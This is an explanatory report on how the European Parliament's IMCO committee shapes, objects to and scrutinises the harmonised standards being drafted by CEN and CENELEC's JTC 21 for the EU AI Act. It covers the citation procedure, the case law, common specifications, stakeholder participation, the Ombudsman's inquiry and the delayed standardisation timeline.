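# The European Parliament's IMCO committee and the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

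## What do harmonised standards do in the AI Act, and what power does IMCO have over them?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and bans some practices. Its next strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which could significantly damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider of such a system is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must manage risks, govern their data, keep logs, inform users, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not put a figure on appropriate accuracy or prescribe a test for biased data. Such details come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that private organisations draft to support an EU law at the request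 of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation, are drafting the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Their members are national standards bodies and committees. In the European Parliament, the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) handles standardisation law, and it shared the lead on the AI Act with the civil liberties committee, LIBE. IMCO has real influence over the rules for setting standards but very little over the content of any one standard.

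Since 1985, under the "New Approach", EU legislators have confined product laws to essential requirements, such as safety, and left the technical detail to standards. The legal case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* credits this method with a significant part in building the internal market. The method is harder to apply to AI, because a standard for AI risk management has to deal with fundamental rights, whereas a standard for gravel deals with things like sulphur content. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre also doubts that a standard can set an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system. It expects the standard to specify how a provider must choose a measure and a threshold, and what evidence must support the choice.

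### From request to citation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) is the basic law on harmonised standards. A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a formal Commission decision that sets the standard's required content and deadline. The standardisation organisations have one month to say whether they accept.

Experts, who join through their national standards bodies, then write the text. For AI, they work in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. European Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. In reply to a 2025 inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the Commission counted seven such officials in JTC 21, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The officials explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not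 draft.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where national members collect comments from anyone interested and cast a first vote. After revision, the national members hold a formal vote, the standard is ratified, and CEN and CENELEC publish it. At this stage it is an ordinary European standard with no special legal effect.

The Commission then assesses the standard. For the AI Act, it plans to rely on its own staff instead of the outside consultants it has often used, but to keep the consultants' checklist. The standard must fit the law without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. If it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a step called citation. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

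A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. In its public guidance on AI standards, the European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts a system's conformity has to disprove it. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so following a cited standard on logging creates no presumption about human oversight.

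Regulation 1025/2012 defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". But the requirements of the AI Act are compulsory, so a provider without a standard must find its own way to meet them and produce its own proof. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider must describe those solutions in detail in its technical documentation. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they apply cited standards. Otherwise they must bring in an independent assessor, known as a notified body.

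### Why a cited standard is part of EU law

For decades, lawyers thought standards were outside the law because they were voluntary. This still seemed self-evident in 2014, according to *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017). That consensus ended with a dispute over rock aggregate that Irish Asphalt had sold to a builder, James Elliott Construction. Pyrite in the aggregate had caused defects in the concrete. Ireland's High Court found that the aggregate did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly in its sulphur content. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice of the EU could interpret such a standard.

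In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". The Court reasoned from the presumption of conformity, under which a product that meets a cited standard may circulate throughout the EU and member states may not add requirements of their own. Anyone who wants to know whether a product has this right must therefore consult the standard. Manufacturers can prove compliance by other means, but the Court found that this does not remove the standard's legal effects. It also found that CEN's private status did not matter, because the Commission starts, manages and monitors the work, and the legal effects depend on the Commission's decision to publish the standard's reference.

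The ruling limited the presumption to market access, so the Irish courts did not have to apply it when deciding whether the gravel was of merchantable quality under a sales contract. By the same logic, complying with a cited AI standard would help a system onto the market but would not settle a customer's claim that it was unfit for its purpose.

The judgment also bears on the Commission's duties. The Court of Justice noted that, under the 1998 request for gravel standards, CEN's work was subject to "detailed monitoring" and the Commission had to confirm that the final drafts complied with the request. The passage describes one request and sets no general test of how close the monitoring must be. The Ombudsman nonetheless raised it with the Commission in September 2025, after the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about secrecy and industry influence in AI standard-setting.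 The Commission accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring before, during and after drafting. It cited its observers in JTC 21 and a February 2025 review of all the draft AI standards, which had found problems with their level of detail, their scope and the way they fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere in the substance of one that follows the proper procedure and matches the law.

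Closer legal control takes time. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a paper from Parliament's research service, finds that the Court's rulings raised the legal status of standards and so made their slow delivery even slower.

### Writing the rules for standard-setters

IMCO's most effective tool is legislation. It prepares Parliament's position on standardisation law, which Parliament adopts jointly with the Council of member states' ministers. It can also use a product law to set out what standards should achieve and what happens if they are not produced, as Parliament did in Articles 40 and 41 of the AI Act. However, IMCO cannot amend anything until the Commission makes a proposal, and a law can shape how standards are drafted but does not set the wording of a particular standard.

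A small reform in 2022 shows the instrument at work. The Commission had proposed a change to Regulation 1025/2012 on who decides inside the standardisation organisations. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, steered it through IMCO as rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position. Agence Europe's *European Parliament stresses inclusive dimension of standardisation strategy* recorded a committee vote of 43 to 1 on 12 July. The result, Regulation 2022/2480, reserves three kinds of decision on the standards that the Commission requests to the representatives of national standards bodies:

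- whether to accept or refuse a request;
- whether to accept the new work items needed to fulfil it;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard.

CEN and CENELEC already worked through national representation. The third recognised organisation, the telecommunications institute ETSI, works through direct participation, so the reform probably changed more there. Under the reform, a technology company cannot itself cast a deciding vote on a standard for the AI Act, but it can still send experts to JTC 21 through a national body to help write the standards.

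### Resolutions, hearings and the working group

IMCO can also draft resolutions on its own initiative. These state Parliament's view but do not bind the Commission. Parliament used one in July 2017, after the gravel case, to ask for more control and accountability in standard-setting. It set out its view more fully in *A standardisation strategy for the Single Market* (2023), for which Adam Bielan, a Polish conservative, was rapporteur. Parliament adopted that resolution on 9 May 2023 by 501 votes to 8, with 41 abstentions.

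Members welcomed the Commission's wish to speed up standardisation, and acknowledged that delays had left firms, authorities and civil society without standards in several sectors. Yet they ranked speed below public consultation, consensus, inclusiveness and a proper check that standards meet the law. They wanted stable criteria for that check and enough staff and money to do it on time. They also asked for long-term funding to help small firms and consumer organisations take part in standardisation, and for more small firms to take part at national level. Finally, they wanted the Commission's new chief standardisation officer to keep Parliament informed so that it could scrutinise the work at a technical level.

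According to the European Parliament's summary, IMCO's report to the full Parliament attributed the long delays to various causes and asked the Commission to avoid over-prescriptive requests. Members argued that too much detail leaves experts less room to find a timely solution and makes standards harder to future-proof. The argument has practical merit, but it is in tension with the gravel judgment, in which the judges relied partly on how precisely the Commission had defined the task. Bielan's view of the law was even further from the Court's. In *Adam Bielan*, a statement from his political group, the ECR, he called standards a product of the market that "should not be seen as EU law".

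Members also disagreed about whether standards should address fundamental rights. Parltrack, a site that follows parliamentary files, lists 156 committee amendments to the resolution. One would have declared that standards "shall not address fundamental rights". Another proposed that standards supply technical solutions for respecting rights. Where standards were late or unfit, it called for common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. The Commission issued its first request for AI standards in the same month as the plenary vote, and those standards have to address risks to fundamental rights.

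IMCO can hear directly from the people who run the standards system by holding hearings. Elena Santiago Cid, the director general of CEN and CENELEC, spoke at one in January while the committee was preparing the 2023 report (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). But CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and take no instructions from Parliament. Parliament can demand more of the Commission, because the EU treaties oblige it to answer members' questions and Regulation 1025/2012 requires it to report to Parliament every five years on how the system is working.

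IMCO and LIBE also have a standing joint working group on the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act. Its co-chairs are Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, for IMCO, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, for LIBE (Kroet, 2024, *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*). The group meets monthly and includes members of the legal affairs, industry and culture committees. McNamara told national parliamentarians in April 2026 that it had met standardisation bodies, according to a report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (Keuten, 2026, *Échange interparlementaire*). The outcome of that exchange is hard to trace. The European Parliament's web page on the group lists the dates of ten reports back to committee but not their subjects. The one meeting it describes, on 4 February 2026, dealt with the labelling of AI-generated content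 and with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025.

The group cannot instruct anyone, but its members can use what they learn in their other work. In January 2025 Benifei presented its criticisms to IMCO (Agence Europe, *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*). A year later McNamara became LIBE's rapporteur on the Omnibus, so he could propose amendments based on the group's scrutiny (Agence Europe, *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act*, 2026).

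### Requests and objections

Parliament can neither amend nor veto a standardisation request. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult the European standardisation organisations and the four EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. It must also consult the committee set up under the relevant product law, or other experts in the field if no such committee exists, and notify stakeholders. A committee of member-state representatives then votes on the draft and can block it. Regulation 1025/2012 gives Parliament no role in this process. Under the EU's general rules on implementing decisions, Parliament may object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but the Commission only has to review the draft and may keep it unchanged. Parliament can, however, block a Commission update to the regulation's list of recognised standardisation organisations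 by objecting within two months.

Once a harmonised standard is finished, Article 11 of the regulation gives Parliament and any member state a formal right to object that it "does not entirely satisfy" the legal requirements it aims to cover. Parliament's right dates from 2012, and *European standardisation* (2012), the European Parliament's summary of the law, attributes it to Parliament's equal standing with the Council as a legislator. The objector must send the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission then consults the relevant committee or experts and decides. If the reference to the standard has not yet been published, the Commission can publish it, publish it with restrictions or refuse to publish it. If the reference has already been published, the Commission can maintain, restrict or withdraw it.

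The decision therefore stays with the Commission, which under Article 11 does not have to suspend a cited standard while it considers an objection. Member states have more power than Parliament here too, since their representatives vote on any decision to maintain, restrict or withdraw a citation and can block it. The right to object belongs to Parliament as a whole, so IMCO could prepare an objection but not lodge one itself. To be persuasive, its members would need enough technical knowledge to show where a standard on, say, data quality falls short of the Act. A complaint that large companies dominated the drafting would not be enough on its own. Parliament cannot use Article 11 to object to a standard's lateness, because the article applies only to standards that already exist.

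## What did Parliament write into the AI Act about standards, and who takes part in drafting them?

Parliament had a chance to plan for late standards while the AI Act was still a bill. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with standards in two short articles. Article 40 gave a presumption of conformity to high-risk systems that follow cited standards. Article 41 allowed the Commission to write common specifications if it found the standards missing or inadequate. IMCO and LIBE prepared Parliament's position, which made twelve amendments to these articles. The full Parliament adopted the position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. After negotiations with the Council, the European Parliament (2024) adopted the agreed text on 13 March.

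| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of standardisation requests | Nothing specific | Within two months of the Act's entry into force | "Without undue delay" |
| Consultation on requests | Nothing specific | AI Office and advisory forum | AI Board and stakeholders, including the advisory forum |
| Balanced representation | Nothing specific | A duty to ensure it | A duty to seek it |
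| Fundamental rights | A reason to adopt common specifications | A subject for common specifications, but not a separate reason to adopt them | A reason to adopt them if standards neglect rights |
| Common specifications | Largely at the Commission's discretion | Only after a request for standards has failed | Only after a request has failed, with no citation expected soon |

### What survived the negotiations

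Parliament's deadline for requesting standards would have fallen at the start of October 2024. The Commission had sent a first request in 2023, before the Act was adopted, and in 2025 replaced it with one based on the final text. The deadline might have brought the second request forward by some months, but it would not have hurried the drafters, because the amendment set no deadline for them.

Parliament got much of what it wanted on consultation. It had imagined the AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the office that exists today is part of the Commission. The Act therefore names the AI Board, where member states sit, as a body to consult, and keeps the advisory forum of outside stakeholders. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* objects that this participation is non-binding and so allows large corporations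 to keep dominating the process.

The final Act softened Parliament's clause on balanced representation. Parliament wanted everyone involved in standardisation to "ensure a balanced representation of interests" and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. Under the Act, they must "seek" to improve governance that ensures these things. Neither version defines balance or sets a penalty for failing to achieve it. The Act requires the Commission to ask the standardisation organisations for evidence of their best efforts, but that evidence concerns the scope, clarity and consistency of the standards. The Commission's standardisation request partly addresses this. The Commission told the Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on, among other things, how they have helped small firms and civil society to participate.

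Parliament also wanted to require standard-setters to take account of a set of principles for trustworthy AI that it had added elsewhere in the bill, but the final Act does not include that duty. The Act still refers to fundamental rights here, but only to specify which international standards participants should take into account.

Some less prominent amendments made it into the Act, at least in part. Parliament extended the presumption of conformity to "foundation models", and the Act does the same for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act also requires member states to help small firms take part in standardisation, as Parliament had asked. Parliament wanted the Commission to write common specifications for reporting the energy and resources that high-risk systems use, but the Act instead makes this a subject for standardisation requests. Parliament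 and the Council negotiated the final wording, so the Council may also have supported the clauses that survived.

The current text of Article 40, in the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, also requires the Commission to request standards or related documents that help firms comply with the AI Act and older product laws together. This provision was not in the 2024 version and appears to come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

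### When the Commission may write the rules itself

The biggest change was to common specifications. Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission could adopt them whenever it considered standards insufficient or saw a specific concern about safety or fundamental rights. Parliament replaced this discretion with conditions, and the 2024 Act kept that approach. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and one of these things must then have happened:

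- no standardisation organisation accepted the request;
- the standards missed the deadline;
- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

A further condition is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, and that the Commission does not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. This limits the ground concerning fundamental rights, because the condition is not met if the Commission has already cited a standard, even a weak one. The Commission would presumably have to withdraw the citation first. Parliament's version had an exception for existing standards that needed revision, but the Act does not.

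The Commission must also consult the advisory forum and tell the member-state committee on standardisation that it considers the conditions met. Member-state representatives then vote on the draft.

A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited harmonised standard. However, a provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which it need not do when it departs from a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping parts of the specification. A member state that finds a specification inadequate can ask the Commission to reconsider it, but Article 41 gives Parliament no such right.

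The case for common specifications is strongest when standards are late. A common specification would spare providers from devising their own proof of compliance, and anyone could read it for free because it would be EU legislation. The Commission could also use one when standard-setters do too little to address fundamental rights.

*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that common specifications should be reserved for well-defined exceptional cases. According to the brief, it is unclear who would draft them, or whether the process would be as open and consensus-based as it is for harmonised standards. They could also diverge from international standards, which World Trade Organization rules require governments to use as a basis for technical regulation. Copying international standards would raise copyright problems, because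 the organisations that own the standards sell them.

Some of these objections carry less weight for AI. Article 41 already requires a request for standards and consultation of the advisory forum. European AI standards will also have to differ from international ones in places. For instance, the Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement. It found that the standard covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

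Losing outside expertise is a more serious problem. About a dozen officials reviewed the draft AI standards for the Commission in February 2025, whereas JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. Writing detailed specifications for every requirement would be much more work than reviewing drafts.

In February 2026, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was "not planning to develop common specifications" at that stage. It was concerned about the delay and said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. Guidance may help a provider understand the law, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, which for now depends on the standards from JTC 21.

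### Counting the experts

The experts in JTC 21 will have to make discretionary choices about the right level of safety and protection of rights, as well as technical decisions, according to the European Ombudsman's letter opening her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, an academic article, points out that harmonised standards have never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights.

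CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used LinkedIn and other websites to identify 143 people who said they worked in JTC 21 or were named by others as members. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 worked for consultancies (55% combined), 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%), and 13 came from civil society (9%). More than half of the corporate representatives were from European companies, though most of those companies had only one. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees among the 143.

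In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It defended this as a feature of highly technical work and said that civil society was much better represented than in other areas of product safety.

Two months later, on 14 March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire about experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The European Commission has since reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two exercises counted different people in different ways, which may explain why this seems to contradict the earlier finding. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the experts it could find online and could not confirm every membership. The questionnaire counted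 only those who answered, and outsiders cannot check how many did because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

The results may depend heavily on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with corporations, though it noted that it is unclear whose interests they represent. If it had counted them separately, the corporate share of its sample would have fallen from 55% to 38%. The Commission's summary does not mention consultants, so the questionnaire may have counted some of them as independents. The Commission has no official figures to settle this. The membership list it can see shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

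Even an accurate count of participants would not measure influence. A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and "all have the same line manager". An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. Both accounts come from unnamed insiders and were published by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

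National committees decide how each country votes. Few publish their membership, but Corporate Europe Observatory found an industry majority in all three it examined. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee's members and two of the British committee's 89. The Dutch committee had 30 industry members out of 52. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21, although delegation leaders have to present the position agreed by their national committee.

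### The four funded organisations

The four EU-funded stakeholder organisations have a place in the work, but no vote. All four follow the AI standards, and the European Commission describes their roles and average annual EU funding as follows:

- Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It receives €1.65 million.
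- ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group and set up a task force on AI and consumers in 2025. It receives €1.37 million.
- The Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) mostly monitors the work and seems to take little part in technical discussions. It receives €833,000.
- The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness and is active in several working groups. It receives €366,000.

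The money, about €4.2 million in all, pays for work on all kinds of standards, not only those on AI. A Commission evaluation found that it covers most of the organisations' costs. They still struggle with the length of the process and the expense of taking part. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings and pulling together all the feedback "is a full-time job".

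Civil society groups still have some influence. SBS leads the working group drafting some of the main standards, which is an important position because the leader judges when the group has reached consensus. Other participants include the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of rights in the drafts. However, the national delegations can still outvote them at the end.

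### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS leads. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold them. Corporate Europe Observatory had already complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. She opened an inquiry, case 1974/2025/MIK, on 26 September.

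The group wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under its proposal, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations and do more to balance the interests represented. Consultants would name their clients, and the minutes and working documents would be public.

The complaint relied partly on a judgment of March 2024, *Public.Resource.Org*. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards form part of EU law. The ruling also affected the supply of standards. According to Kommerskollegium, the Commission has since received no harmonised standards for citation that are based on texts from ISO and IEC, the main international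 standards bodies, and the two bodies are in litigation with the Commission.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that the judgment does not apply to drafts, since only citation gives a standard legal effect and no AI standard had been cited. It added that minutes and experts' contributions are not law, and that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which the Commission argued would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of their expertise.

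The argument about conflicts of interest is a good reason not to ban company experts, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret. The argument about drafts fits the Court's reasoning, but it gives the public a right to see the text only after the important choices have been made. People can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, though the experts have settled much of its content by then. The Commission has also suggested that anyone interested can see the documents by joining a national standards body. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access had taken nine months.

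In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standardisation organisations.

*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standard-setters accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standard-setters' procedures more transparent, and made a series of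 suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. The Commission has more influence over them because it writes the standardisation requests and helps fund both organisations. In the AI request, it already requires them to report on who takes part, and it could probably ask them to publish those reports.

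## What did the Commission ask CEN and CENELEC for, and why were the standards late?

The Commission asked for AI standards before the AI Act was law. It sent its first request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. The request's official reference is C(2023)3215, though standard-setters call it M/593. In June 2025 the Commission replaced it with M/613, set out in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), reference C(2025)3871. The new request kept the same ten subjects, updated the detailed requirements to match the final Act, and set a new deadline.

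### The deadlines

Accounts of when the standards were due can differ because there are four relevant dates:

- April 2025 was the deadline in the first request, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline of the law.
- 31 August 2025 was the deadline in the replacement.
- The fourth quarter of 2026 is the target that CEN and CENELEC set themselves in October 2025.
- 28 February 2027 is the day the replacement request expires.

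CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines. The second was never realistic, since the Commission adopted the replacement request only ten weeks before the standards were due. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry for the draft on cybersecurity, gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for sending that draft out for public comment (the "enquiry" stage), four days before the finished standard was due. The draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026.

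The August deadline may have looked more achievable when the Commission first drafted the replacement. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the amendment to 14 January 2025, which probably refers to that earlier draft.

Under the first request, CEN and CENELEC reported to the European Commission every six months, and their September 2024 report warned of significant delays. The replacement request required a report every three months. The Commission's later reply to the Ombudsman still gave the interval as six months, but the decision sets it at three. Three months from the date of the decision fell after the August deadline, so more frequent reporting could do little to help CEN and CENELEC meet it.

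### What the standards have to cover

The European Commission asked for a single system of standards with a common vocabulary. Where applicable, the standards had to include test methods and criteria that could be checked objectively. CEN and CENELEC also had to involve experts on fundamental rights and data protection, consider the costs to small firms, and make the standards consistent with those for products that already have their own EU safety laws.

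The instructions on accuracy show how hard this is. The Commission defined accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing it with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure of it. A system that screens for a rare disease could be right 99% of the time by telling everyone they are healthy. The standard must therefore require providers to choose suitable measures, declare them and test against them, taking into account the harm errors could cause. Where justified, it must also set out measures for particular kinds of system.

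The table matches the ten subjects to articles of the Act and to JTC 21's main documents. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The document numbers come mostly from lists on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. In October 2026, European Parliament Research listed every standard except the one on quality management as "in development", a status that can include drafts in public enquiry.

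| Subject | Article | Main documents | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 on datasets; prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
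| Accuracy and robustness (two subjects) | 15 | A draft numbered prEN 18229-2 in 2025 and since renumbered; prEN 18281 on computer vision | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Sent to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | A draft from the working group that SBS leads | In development |

No separate standard covers the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. CEN and CENELEC have to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management. By October 2026 the Commission had also not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, according to European Parliament Research. It instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

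### Drafting for an unfinished law

When the experts began work on the first request, the Act was still a proposal. Parliament adopted its amendments the following month, and the final Act was published in the Official Journal only in July 2024. The Commission had announced in its 2024 work programme for standardisation that it would revise the request, but it did not adopt the revision until June 2025. The experts' formal instructions were therefore based on a superseded bill for most of the drafting period.

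This explains only part of the delay. The ten subjects never changed, and the first draft did not reach public enquiry until fifteen months after the Act was published. Waiting for the final text would have avoided some redrafting, but the experts would have lost more than a year of preparation.

The law changed again while they were working. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. ETUC said in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that it did not expect the proposal to affect JTC 21's work significantly.

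### No international standard to copy

European standard-setters normally prefer to build on international standards, and an agreement between CEN and the international body ISO lets CEN adopt ISO's texts in full. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, was the obvious candidate for quality management, but the European Commission rejected it because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed from the Act's.

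Under the Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO's management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's aims, which can be good or bad. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects older applicants. If few of them find out and complain, the tool's maker may face little business risk, even though the applicants miss out on jobs. A management system focused on the company's own aims could give this problem low priority, which would not be possible in a system designed for the Act.

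The Commission's 2025 request allows international standards as a basis if their definitions, objectives and requirements are consistent with the Act. But by September 2024 JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and its sister body IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Working alone gave the committee more freedom to follow the Act, but it also had to write more of the text itself. When the Commission extended the deadline in 2025, it described the subject matter as "technically complex and novel".

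### Consensus in a large committee

JTC 21 also had to get its more than 200 experts to agree. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as ETUC and ANEC, that can also comment on drafts. National bodies have to settle their positions before they comment or vote, so the same argument can happen in a national committee and then again in JTC 21.

A presentation circulated by the Council of the EU in 2025 described JTC 21's secretariat as paying "extraordinarily close attention" to consensus-building and progress. It included requests for national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. These requests suggest that weak comments and inexperience were slowing the work, though the presentation did not measure either.

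The Commission has given CEN and CENELEC several grants to help with the AI standards. Grants of this kind can pay for secretariat support or outside experts. Another EU-backed programme, StandICT.eu, has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts working on digital standards of all kinds, according to the Commission. Funding can allow experts to spend more time on standards, but it does not resolve disagreements about what a standard should require.

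### Faults in the February 2025 drafts

One such disagreement was about how specific the standards should be. The Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, and faulted both their level of specificity and their structure. It used the same checklist it plans to apply to the finished standards.

Standards that apply across sectors are hard to write at the right level of detail. If a clause only requires "appropriate" data, it repeats the law and gives an inspector nothing to test. But no single error rate would suit every high-risk system. Under the Commission's request, a standard can instead set out a range of technical solutions and explain how a provider should choose among them. Experts then have to agree on the range and on the rules for choosing, which takes longer than agreeing on a general principle.

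The checklist itself fits some of the subjects badly, because it calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. That works for logging, which is a function of the AI system, but a quality management standard is largely about how the company organises its work.

JTC 21 later reorganised some of its drafts. In 2025 Portail Qualité listed one document covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but its 2026 list has a separate document for each. JTC 21 may have split the document in response to the Commission's criticism of the drafts' structure. Separate documents are easier to match to separate articles of the Act, but JTC 21 has to keep them consistent and take each one through approval.

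The review probably added work in the short term, since the experts had to fix the faults it found, but it may have saved time overall. When the Commission relied on outside consultants to assess standards in other fields, it often discovered such faults only after a standard was finished, and then rejected it or sent it back for revision.

### The October 2025 shortcut

Both deadlines had passed by October 2025. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aiming to have the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes.

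First, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The group would then send each draft to the relevant working group "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard after a positive enquiry vote, skipping the usual revision and formal vote. JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

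CEN and CENELEC defended the package as a temporary response to urgent demand. They said they had consulted their institutional partners and the four funded stakeholder organisations. They stressed that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders.

This is a fair defence against the charge of drafting in secret, but a working group that receives a nearly finished text "for information" still has less influence than one that writes it. Choosing from experts who are already active also favours people whose employers pay for their time, which could disadvantage small firms and campaign groups.

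Postponing the comments is the more serious problem. Suppose a consumer group finds during the enquiry that a test for bias misses an important form of discrimination. If the national members vote in favour, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard with the gap, and the Commission has to decide whether to cite it. If it does, providers can rely on the flawed version until a better one replaces it. The shortcut therefore makes the Commission's own assessment more important. It also gives national members with serious objections a reason to vote against a draft at the enquiry, because they may not get a second vote.

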